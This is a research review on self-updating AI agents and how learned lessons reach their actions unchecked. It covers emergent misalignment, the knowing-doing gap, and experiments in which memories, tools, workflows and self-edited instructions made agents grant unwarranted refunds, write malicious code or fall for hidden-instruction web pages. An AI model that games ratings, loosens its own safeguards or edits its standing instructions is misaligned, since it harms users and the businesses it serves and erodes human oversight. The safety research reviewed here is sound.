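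A learner that chooses its own data can need much less of it. Gwern cites a toy problem in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to get the error below $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suppose the kitchen shop wants to know the smallest voucher that customers will accept in place of a refund. Assume for simplicity that all customers have the same limit, somewhere between 0 and 100 euros. To find that limit to within 10 cents from records of random offers, the shop needs on the order of 1,000 offers. If it can choose each offer, it needs only 10, because it can start at 50 euros and halve the remaining range each time.

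But most of what counts as an action in this argument has no effect outside the system. The essay's list includes choosing which part of an image a network examines, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and how large its training steps are. AlphaGo's moves against itself changed only a simulated board. All of this is learning by the definition used here, and it can happen inside a training process that affects no customers and ends in an update check. The argument still applies when the information exists only in the outside world. The shop can't simulate the voucher offers, for example, because it would already need to know how its customers respond.

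### Letting someone else act

For that remaining case, somebody has to act, but it need not be the system that learns. Drexler's fleet of cars, for example, sends its experience to one central learner. The same arrangement can leave the decision to explore to a person. Suppose 1,000 shops run copies of the refund agent. To test whether instant refunds attract fraud, 50 of them can offer such refunds for two weeks while the rest carry on as before, and the central learner then compares the results. This is still exploration, but a person approves it and sets its budget and end date.

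Drexler goes further and claims that because a development process can do the improving, agents that thoroughly modify themselves "lose their instrumental value" even as they become easier to build. Gwern describes him as accepting the benefits of agency but still expecting narrow tools to win economically. The two disagree mainly about how much is lost by learning centrally. Central learning adds delay, which matters more when the relevant facts change quickly.

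*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the acting altogether by building a "Scientist AI", a system that models the world but pursues no goals in it. One component, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is, given the question and the context. Both track their own uncertainty. The paper proposes using the system for research, to help build more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit that people had set.

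Their answer to the exploration argument is that a system which predicts can also design experiments. A standard way to do this is to pick the experiment $e$ with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory $T$ is true:

$$\mathrm{gain}(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(T \mid e, y)\big]$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and $y$ is the result, which nobody knows yet. People decide whether to run the experiment. The system still steers its own education, as Gwern says a good learner must, but through a request that someone can refuse. It also inherits the slow human in the loop.

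Advice can change the world too. Gwern points out that a navigation app only lists routes, but so many drivers follow them that the app changes the traffic. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about election forecasts that influence the vote. They propose asking the system what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or where its answers affect nobody. That removes the incentive to make a forecast come true, but the answer may be wrong in the real world, where people act on it. For example, a navigation app might recommend a road that would be empty without the app, and the drivers who follow the recommendation would then jam it.

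The 2025 paper also proposes a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world and has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to honest probabilities. The paper contrasts this with evidence that today's models become more prone to deception as training grows. But it is a research plan, which Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to carry out, and it can't show that such a system would keep up with the agents it is meant to restrain.

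### A fixed system in a changing world

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should never stop learning, because a system that has learned enough for today may not have learned enough for next year. They limit the claim to what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent still receives a reward signal while in service but cannot reach the best possible policy, because the world is too complicated for it or its training was too short. The claim does not cover a program that plays perfect checkers, because it has nothing left to learn.

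They name four sources of change:

- The agent's own actions change its surroundings. A service that keeps recommending one kind of video changes what its users like, and a shop that gives instant refunds will attract people who want instant refunds.
- The surroundings change by themselves, with the seasons, the market, the law or the wear on a machine.
- The goals change, because managers or regulators decide that something else now counts as good work.
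- Situations turn up that no finite training phase contained. The worst are rare and very costly events that the agent treats as impossible.

The usual remedy is to retrain from time to time. Performance then follows a sawtooth, falling after each release until the next one restores it. A little arithmetic shows what this costs when the decline is steady. Suppose quality drops by $d$ points for every day since the training data ended, the developer releases a new version every $T$ days, and testing and review take $L$ days before each release. The average loss is

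$$d\left(L + \frac{T}{2}\right)$$

In a hypothetical case, a shop's refund agent loses 0.1 points of accuracy a day, and the shop retrains it every 30 days. Without review, the agent averages 1.5 points below its best. If the shop reviews each version for three days before releasing it, the average gap grows to 1.8 points. The shop could well decide that knowing what its agent has learned is worth the extra 0.3 points.

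Periodic retraining works well when conditions change slowly. It also works well when goals change, since the people who change them know when they did it. It works badly when something new happens suddenly, because the old version keeps making the same mistake until the next release. Changes that the agent itself causes are also a problem, because each new version alters customers' behaviour again and so makes its own training data out of date.

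Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people decide when to retrain and in which direction, which limits the agent to what people know. They would rather have the agent decide. For someone responsible for oversight, however, that decision is the one people should keep.

The evidence offered for joining learning and acting doesn't show that they must be joined. In a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a continual learner keeps working while a fixed policy fails, but the fixed policy is never retrained. The main commercial example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers roll out a model and collect the data for the next one in 1.5 to 2 hours. A new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is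 a real improvement, but Cursor Tab improves by releasing new versions, which is periodic retraining at very short intervals. The figures don't show how much smaller the gain would have been with weekly releases.

A system that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021 comes closer to what they have in mind. It matches drivers with riders and updates its estimates from the results as they come in. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes the next decision, which makes this a good case for learning on the spot. The company credited the system with millions of additional rides and over $30 million in additional revenue a year. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the worldwide launch they ran long experiments that alternated between the old and new methods. Those experiments tested the way the system learns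 rather than its individual updates, which nobody could have reviewed separately.

Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that a fixed system is safer by arguing that a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both are risky. They are right about degradation, since a frozen system's test results describe its performance under conditions that may no longer hold. But when a system keeps learning, its own behavior can change as well as its surroundings. They also advise practitioners to monitor the learner and keep a fallback policy ready in case it behaves badly. A fallback is only possible if someone can stop the learning and let the acting continue, so the advice depends on the separation that the paper argues against.

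The condition about the reward signal also excludes more systems than it seems to. The paper requires a trustworthy signal and mentions that a degraded sensor could poison the learning. The refund agent's signal is the customer's rating, and customers give high ratings when they receive money. An agent that learned continually from those ratings would quickly learn to grant refunds it shouldn't.

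### Facts that turn into behaviour

Both arguments so far are about performance, so a developer willing to accept a somewhat worse system can disregard them. Accepting worse performance doesn't answer the argument about the network's internals. If changing a model's knowledge also changes its behavior in ways that nobody trained directly, then isolating the training process from the world doesn't stop that knowledge from affecting the model's actions.

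The mildest form is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses something from its training that isn't in its current context. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the experiment that introduced the term. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they later prompted the model to reply as Pangolin, it acted on the description and answered in German.

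Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could connect descriptions of chatbots with their behaviour, in both directions. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the names and habits of fictitious chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots talking. When shown typical replies, the model could correctly name at least one of the chatbots. When the researchers then trained it step by step to behave like one of them, it showed more of the characteristic behaviour if it had already been trained on the description. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights without visible effect and still strengthen the effect of later training. Tolman's rats showed a similar pattern, but here it is harder to detect because a reviewer looks at the two stages of training on different days.

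The model also does not reliably pick out the facts that ought to matter. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces useful generalisation and invented facts to one mechanism, which associates a fact with an implication whether or not the first causes the second. It shows that even a single-layer network can learn to do this, provided it keeps two of its matrices separate instead of merging them. If the kitchen shop's agent trained on a few trade articles about generous retailers, it might start to waive returns. A supervisor who read the articles would have found nothing in them about how this agent should behave.

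Fine-tuning a model in one narrow field can change its behaviour in many others. The worrying form of this is emergent misalignment, in which the model's answers on many unrelated subjects become harmful, deceptive or hostile to its users' interests. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that several groups found this in 2025 after fine-tuning models on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving reckless financial advice. Harmless training can also have broad effects. A model that had learned to give 19th-century names for birds went on to answer other questions as though it were living in the 19th century.

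The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its performance on a test of honesty. Adding an "honesty" signal to the model's internal activity while it wrote reduced the share to between 20.8 and 24.2%, depending on the method.

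It is less clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly in families of more than 200 billion weights. Llama-3.3-70B is well below that size. The two results may differ because the studies used different training data or different definitions of misalignment. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the scores for identical answers shifted substantially with the judge and the threshold, and in which the measure did not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

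In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models mastered their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. For developers who can't stop early because a company sells the training only as a service, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and did not find strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. The two findings are compatible if the last few points of performance on the task do the most harm to behaviour elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues could also predict which questions the model would later answer badly from its internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that part of the result is already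 in the model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports that reading with an intervention. Its starting point is a small set of directions in the network's activity that goes with a certain persona. If the columns of a matrix $V$ hold these directions, at right angles and with length 1, then the operation

$$h \leftarrow h - VV^{\top}h$$

removes them from the activity $h$ and leaves everything else alone. Without the intervention, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. With it in place throughout the fine-tuning, none were. Adding the same directions to an untouched model made it misaligned, and more so at higher doses. But removing the directions from the *training steps* instead of from the activity changed nothing, although that is the more obvious way to filter an update. The network apparently reached the same behaviour by another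 route.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three rival explanations: a hidden persona, the intent that the training data seems to imply, and properties of the training process. It also reports that the remedies tried so far reduce the effect but don't eliminate it, and that some only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves in a particular context. In practice, the cause matters less than how far an update's effects spread, because a test that covers only the update's subject can miss effects elsewhere.

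### Knowing the right move and making another

What an agent knows often has no effect on what it does, so its behaviour can't be reliably predicted from its knowledge. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures it with the bandit problem and the UCB rule described above.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB algorithm, compute every button's score, and then press one. They ran 64 bandits of 50 presses each. The model's calculation identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them it pressed the best button it had already tried, exploiting when its own calculation favoured exploring. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.) Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts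 narrowed the gap, and in a smaller version of the model it raised the share of buttons tried by 12 percentage points. This supports Gwern's view, since practice at acting improved something that further explanation had not.

Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small model, so it matters whether later work finds the same result. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Only 13.7% of the model's calculations were right, and it acted on 41.6% of those. Further training raised the figures to 16.5% and 50.3%. Because so few of the calculations were right, this is weak evidence about the gap between knowing and acting.

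Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked inside the network. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid, and they analysed 3,194 of its decisions. They estimated the agent's belief about its situation from its internal activity, and the value $g$ that it places on each resulting position from its past choices. The gap for an action $a_t$ is the value it gives up compared with the best action under that same belief:

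$$R_t = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[g(\text{result of } a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(\text{result of } a_t)\big]$$

Letting the model reason before it moved cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268 but did not close it. In three reported cases, the model correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The estimate of $g$ is weak. With four possible moves, it predicted the agent's choice only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, so some of the measured gap may be estimation error.

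Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report the largest test in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They gave 18 systems 19,663 situations from games, customer service, web browsing and programming. For each situation, they asked what the next action should be and, separately, a few factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. Most of the systems choose from a list of actions in one step, without written reasoning. A reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, served as a reference. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share was 85%.

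GPT-6.1 Sol made most of its wrong choices in situations where it had all the facts right. This is expected, because it got all the facts right in 94% of situations. It chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations it read correctly and about 30% of those it misread, so knowing the facts helps a great deal but doesn't ensure the right action. Another result bears directly on supervision. When Li and colleagues edited a stated policy, systems read the new rule correctly but acted on it in only 22 to 72% of cases.

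Ordinary software can sometimes turn a system's factual answers into the right action. In generated situations where the facts determine what to do, Li and colleagues used a short program to derive the action from each system's own answers, and accuracy rose to between 96 and 100%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends using an external interpreter when a model writes a correct algorithm but carries it out badly. This approach works when someone can write down how the facts determine the action, which is not the case for the cracked kettle with the suspicious photographs.

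Acting too little is only half of the trouble. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models run the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Every week the model had to write down what it thought was going on before it placed an order. To separate seeing from doing, the authors compared its costs with those of two simple programs. One ignores all the warning signs. The other sees what the model sees and reasons about it by exact probability, though it has the advantage of knowing the true odds. The skill score is

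$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{ignore}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{ignore}} - C_{\text{exact}}}$$

In one run, ignoring the signs cost $9,101, exact reasoning cost $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, for a skill of 0.26.

All four models noticed 84 to 88% of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. Their average skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The negative score means DeepSeek would have saved money by ignoring everything it had correctly noticed. During one two-week canal closure, it ordered 80 units when 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in a run with a blocked port. It recognised the congestion but counted the goods stuck behind it as available stock, so it ordered nothing while its shelves were empty. Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once per scenario, and they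 warn against reading too much into how often shelves were empty after a correct diagnosis, because models tend to notice the severe problems. The differences in cost between models are much harder to dismiss, because the models noticed nearly the same problems.

A supervisor at the kitchen shop can therefore be wrong in two ways about an agent that seems to know what it should. The agent may recite the new returns rule perfectly but keep giving refunds as before, or it may start handling refunds differently after learning something that didn't mention them. Asking the agent what it has learned is worthwhile, but its answer is poor evidence of how it will handle the next return.

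## How does new knowledge reach action unchecked, and what happens then?

In the self-updating design, nobody has to approve a lesson before it influences the agent's work. How the lesson reaches a later action depends on where the system keeps it, which may be in its weights, memory, tools, workflow (the order of steps for handling a task), standing instructions, or a store that several copies of the agent share.

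Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran the broadest set of experiments on these routes. They use the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent changes itself and the change has unintended, harmful results. They worked in the laboratory with models from 2025 or earlier, and other AI models judged most of the answers. Their general rule for an update resembles the one from Zhou and colleagues, but has no check at which anyone could reject the change. In slightly different notation, it is

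$$C' = f(C, \tau, r), \qquad C = (\mathcal{M}, \mathit{mem}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$$

Here $C$ stands for the agent's components, which are its language model $\mathcal{M}$, memory, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and workflow $\mathcal{W}$. As before, $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did, but $r$ is now the feedback and $f$ the update mechanism. The agent uses the new components $C'$ for its next task.

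Suppose the self-updating refund agent records in its memory how often each kind of response has earned a rating of at least 90 out of 100. It has explained the shop's rules to ten customers, and six gave a rating that high. It has arranged four exchanges, and three earned a rating that high. It has never given a refund without a return.

1. A customer has a kettle that works perfectly but no longer likes the colour. The agent refunds her and lets her keep it. This is $\tau$.
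2. She gives a rating of 100. This is $r$.
3. The function $f$ adds the case to the list. Refunds now have a success rate of 100%, from one case, against 75% for exchanges and 60% for explanations. Only the memory has changed.
4. The next customer asks how exchanges work. The agent finds refunds at the top of its list and sends him money.

He is pleased too, so the record for refunds is now two out of two. More cases won't correct the lesson, because the ratings come from the people who receive the money, and the shop that loses it gives no feedback.

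### Memory

A note in memory can affect an agent's actions as soon as the agent retrieves it, perhaps seconds after writing it. Anyone with access to the memory can read or delete the note.

Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent much like the one in the example. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, played the customers and another played the agent, which could see its earlier cases and their ratings. The researchers ran the simulation for 100 rounds and tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

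The test was small, with ten queries, and it is hard to tell how realistic the ratings were. The paper prints instructions for a customer rating the sale of a drone, and they allow a high score only if the seller lies.

For the main test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for more control. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and the success rate of every available action, followed by a new query. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a refund, because refunds had the best record. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound.

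None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the memories. With them, in a run that human judges also checked, the AI judge rated 14 of GPT-5's 40 answers and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 as unsafe. The human judges disagreed with it on at most two answers per model. The models did worst in sales and service and best in finance. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the gunshot victim to hospital and explained that the poor ratings for such advice did not apply to a real emergency. Shao and colleagues suspect that high stakes activate a model's safety training more strongly, which would offer little protection in a low-stakes setting such as a kitchen shop.

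These 40 cases show that models follow bad lessons from memory. They don't show how often agents write such lessons, because the researchers wrote the ones used here. The simulation shows that the problem can arise without a hand-written memory, but not how often it does.

A memory can also make an agent less safe even if it contains no bad lesson. SE-Agent, a programming agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times and saved summaries of the strategies that had succeeded. This raised its success rate on those problems from 46% to 60%. But its refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% before it had these memories to 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memories, it neither clearly refused nor carried out the remaining quarter of the requests.

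The memories came from ordinary software repairs, so it is surprising that they made the agent more willing to write malware. The researchers also told the agent to use the memories to complete the current task, and that instruction may be part of the reason it was more willing to comply.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate team, provide better evidence that the memories matter in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents on seven models learn only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful requests. Attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and test, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. As a control, the team replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. In a browser test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests before it had any memories, 51% with them and 38%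 with the extra instructions, so the length of the context explains very little of the increase.

Zhao and colleagues then examined cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories were ordinary procedures, such as opening a container and placing an object in it. Some were harmless in general but dangerous in the new situation, such as instructions for lighting something. The memories described how to complete a task but not when to refuse one. A supervisor reading them one at a time would have had no reason to reject any. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety as learning continued.

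When the agents also encountered harmful tasks and stored their refusals alongside their successes, they became safer but began to refuse harmless requests.

Deleting memories seems to help. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested models with a prepared memory that stood in for the result of earlier bad learning, and attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers removed that memory. The models were also vulnerable with a more realistic memory system, which organises and revises its own records.

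Many agents store reusable procedures, usually called skills, instead of notes about single cases. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how such a skill carries harm from one task to another. The agent completes a task that includes an unsafe instruction and writes the unsafe step into an otherwise useful skill. Later, it retrieves that skill for a harmless task and follows it. The researchers erased every session but kept the skills, so the original instruction could not have caused the later harm directly. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tested wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session.

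Shao and colleagues tried the simplest repair, which was to tell their agents that memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently. The programming agent then refused 66.9% of the malicious requests, up from 54.4%, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, with no loss in its ordinary programming. In the 40 prepared cases, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The agents were still far less safe than they were without memories.

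Mao and colleagues got better results by checking each skill twice, when the agent writes it and when the agent retrieves it for a later task. This cut the share of new sessions that retrieved an unsafe skill from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the share that ended in harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. Performance on harmless tasks during learning stayed within 0.4 points. The method may be less effective against the memories that Zhao and colleagues studied, because those contained no unsafe step to detect.

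*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 40-case test on eleven newer models. The researchers come from the same Shanghai laboratory as several of the earlier ones, and some worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Averaged over all models and domains, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.5% without the memories to 66% with them. The reminder brought it down to 53%.

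The averages hide large differences. In customer service, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of cases once they had the memories. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% there, and the reminder made no difference. In sales, the same reminder cut GPT-5.2's rate from 100% to 0%, but it made two other models worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, gave no unsafe answers in any domain, so a model can have such memories and not follow them. With about ten cases per domain, a ten-point change is only one case. Even without memories, ten of these models gave unsafe answers in 40 to 80% of sales cases, which is an unexplained difference from the earlier study.

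### Tools the agent builds or imports

An agent that writes a small program for one task can save it as a tool for later tasks, and it may use the tool before the first task is over. A programmer can read the tool's code. Deleting the tool stops further use but does not repair files it has already changed.

Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks on eight models. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a given folder and might write a tool to do so. The second task used another archive, which could contain a file whose path pointed outside the folder to a system file. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This total comprised 34.5% in which the saved tool had a flaw and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary precautions. Inspecting every new tool perfectly would therefore still have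 missed nearly half of the unsafe cases.

In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, but this left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which could have revealed who they were. A reviewer would have been right to approve the tool for customer records, where it worked as intended.

The 65.5% figure does not show that saving tools caused the harm. An agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes, and the researchers didn't report that comparison. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before their agents could save tools, but they count only unsafe results from reusing a saved tool, so an agent without saved tools scores zero by definition. The newer models they tested had rates from 24% (GPT-5.2) to 56% (Gemini 3 Pro). These are mostly lower than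 the earlier figures, but the narrower definition may account for some of the difference.

Agents can also import tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, in 371 variations, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, but only 7.28% of the time. The instructions told the agents to rely mainly on the project's description and to use the code only for reference, so it is not surprising that they missed the malicious code. When the researchers asked the agents to assess a project's safety first, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

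The same kind of reminder affected the newer models very unevenly. It reduced the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro adopted the malicious projects from 95% to 3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 86% to 3%. The rate for Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot, only fell from 88% to 87%. Some models can evidently find the hidden code but don't look for it unless asked. For tools the models had written themselves, the reminder lowered Gemini's unsafe rate from 56% to 16% but left Claude's at 40%.

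### Workflow and standing instructions

A change to the workflow affects every task from the next run onwards. The workflow is usually a short program, so people can easily read it and restore an earlier version, but they can't as easily tell how it affects safety.

Shao and colleagues used an automatic method called AFlow to search for the workflow that solved the most programming problems. The search started with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of changes, the best version made three independent attempts and then had the model select one. Accuracy on a set of programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of the malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

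The new workflow contains nothing about malicious code, and the model's weights are the same as before. The trouble comes from the selection step, which prefers detailed answers. In one case it passed over an attempt that only printed a message and chose one that really contacted an attacker's server. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, and the selection step picks working code whenever any attempt provides it, then the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

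$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, because three attempts by one model at the same request are not really independent. The same thing could happen at the kitchen shop if the agent drafted three replies to every complaint and sent the one customers were likely to rate highest, which would tend to be the most generous.

The researchers added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers. Refusals rose to 13.1% and attack success fell to 77.5%, which is still much worse than the original workflow. Someone also had to find out which step was responsible before making the repair.

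Standing instructions are the text that the software puts into the agent's context at the start of every run. A note can affect an agent only after the agent retrieves it, but an edit to the standing instructions can influence everything the agent does from the next run on. OpenClaw, a free agent program that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, manage files and browse the web, keeps these instructions in a file called SOUL.md. The agent can edit this file.

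Liu and colleagues ran their own OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, where they read real posts. The study used four models and three versions of the agents' instructions, from trusting to cautious. Some agents rewrote their instructions in response to what they read. Agents running MiniMax-M2.1 were especially active in doing this, while those running the weaker models read the posts but didn't change their instructions. Agents with cautious instructions also tended to leave them unchanged.

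The changes did not make the agents easier to attack. The researchers used 30 web pages with hidden instructions, disguised as pages from the agent's own platform or from banks, employers or government offices. MiniMax-M2.1 fell for one page before the rewrite and none after it. The number of successful attacks fell from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, and from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B. But all four used the file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten, so this is evidence about one set of edits, not about four agents that each improved themselves.

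The agents probably became more suspicious because many of the posts they read recommended it. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 were about safety, and Liu and colleagues suspect that people had influenced what appeared there. A forum full of advice on pleasing customers might have made the agents less suspicious. The test measured only resistance to hidden instructions, so the edits may also have changed the agents' behaviour in ways it did not measure.

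### Weights

A change to a model's weights does not affect users until the new weights are deployed. After that, it can affect any answer, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the model has learned. The practical way to undo the change is to restore an earlier set of weights, which also removes anything useful the model has learned since.

Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained on data they generated themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. One small coding model, with about 7 billion weights, improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics test after this training. But its refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and its share of safe responses to a broader set of harmful requests fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Safety declined in every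 model they tested that had trained on self-generated data. When they repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually, without the sudden drop seen in the service agent's memory.

The researchers inspected the coding model's self-generated tasks and solutions and found nothing harmful in them. This distinguishes the result from emergent misalignment, where researchers usually train a model on bad examples deliberately. When the original model was instead trained to imitate the correct solutions, safety fell even further, to 52.25%. Training for one kind of task seems to weaken safety training even when the task is harmless, although the researchers describe this experiment as preliminary. The original coding model already complied with most malicious requests, so the results may not carry over to a commercial model with much stronger safety training.

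They found a similar decline in SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets itself harder exercises as it improves. The share of risky tasks in which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Some of that increase could reflect skill, since a better computer user can complete more tasks of any kind. But the agent also stopped refusing some harmful instructions, which greater skill doesn't explain.

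The share of safe responses from one of the Absolute Zero models fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. The researchers then trained that model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, which raised the share to 62.75%. Someone has to supply those examples and repeat the training after further learning, so the system no longer improves entirely by itself.

Cursor trains its commercial model Composer on live user interactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, a person who spent a working day studying one version would finish after the next had appeared, so the automatic tests before each release matter a great deal. Commercial success cannot replace those tests. Cursor Tab's higher acceptance rate, for example, shows that programmers liked its suggestions, but an acceptance rate would not reveal a drop in refusals like that seen in the self-trained models.

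Changes to weights can be easier to undo if the developer plans for it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn after deployment, finds that researchers increasingly put the changes into small, reversible modules and leave the main weights unchanged. A developer can then remove a module without losing the rest.

### Stores shared between copies

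Several copies of an agent can share a memory, a skill library or a set of weights. A lesson from one copy can then affect the actions of all the others as soon as they read it, even though the people supervising them never saw the experience it came from.

A shared memory lets the copies collect misleading experience faster, as well as useful experience. Suppose the refund agent handles 20 conversations a day at each shop, and one conversation in 2,000 ends with a wrong refund and a perfect rating. A single shop would see this about once in 100 days. If 1,000 shops share a memory, about ten of these cases enter it every day, and any one of them could mislead the copies at every shop.

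None of the experiments described here tested a large group of agents with a common store. The closest evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, because an agent that starts a fresh session with an old skill library is in much the same position as a new copy that joins a shared library. The harm carried over in 15 of their 21 combinations.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay clearly acted without adequate review, but it is weak evidence about learning, even though it is often cited as the classic example of a system that learned bad behaviour from the public. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability, but did not say in its apology what the vulnerability was. Some of the offensive messages appeared because users had found that Tay would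 repeat text on request, which requires no learning. Tay also wrote offensive messages of its own, but the public record doesn't establish whether they came from lasting changes to the system, from the conversation at the time or from its original data.

| Route | What the system writes | When it first affects an action | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Changes to the numbers in the network | When the new version enters service, within hours for Composer | Nobody, reliably | Restore earlier weights, or remove the module that holds the change |
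| Memory | Notes, past cases and skills | At the next retrieval, possibly seconds later | Anyone with access, though the effect may not be obvious | Delete the entry and any later entries based on it |
| Tools | Program code, the agent's own or imported | Possibly during the same task | A programmer | Delete the tool and repair anything it changed |
| Workflow | The order of steps and the rules for choosing between answers | At the next run | A programmer, though the effect on safety may not be obvious | Restore the earlier version |
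| Standing instructions | Text that enters the context at the start of every run | Usually at the next run | Anyone with access | Restore the earlier text |
| Shared store | Any of these, for many copies | When any copy next uses it | Depends on what the store holds | Remove it from the store, then check what each copy has derived from it |

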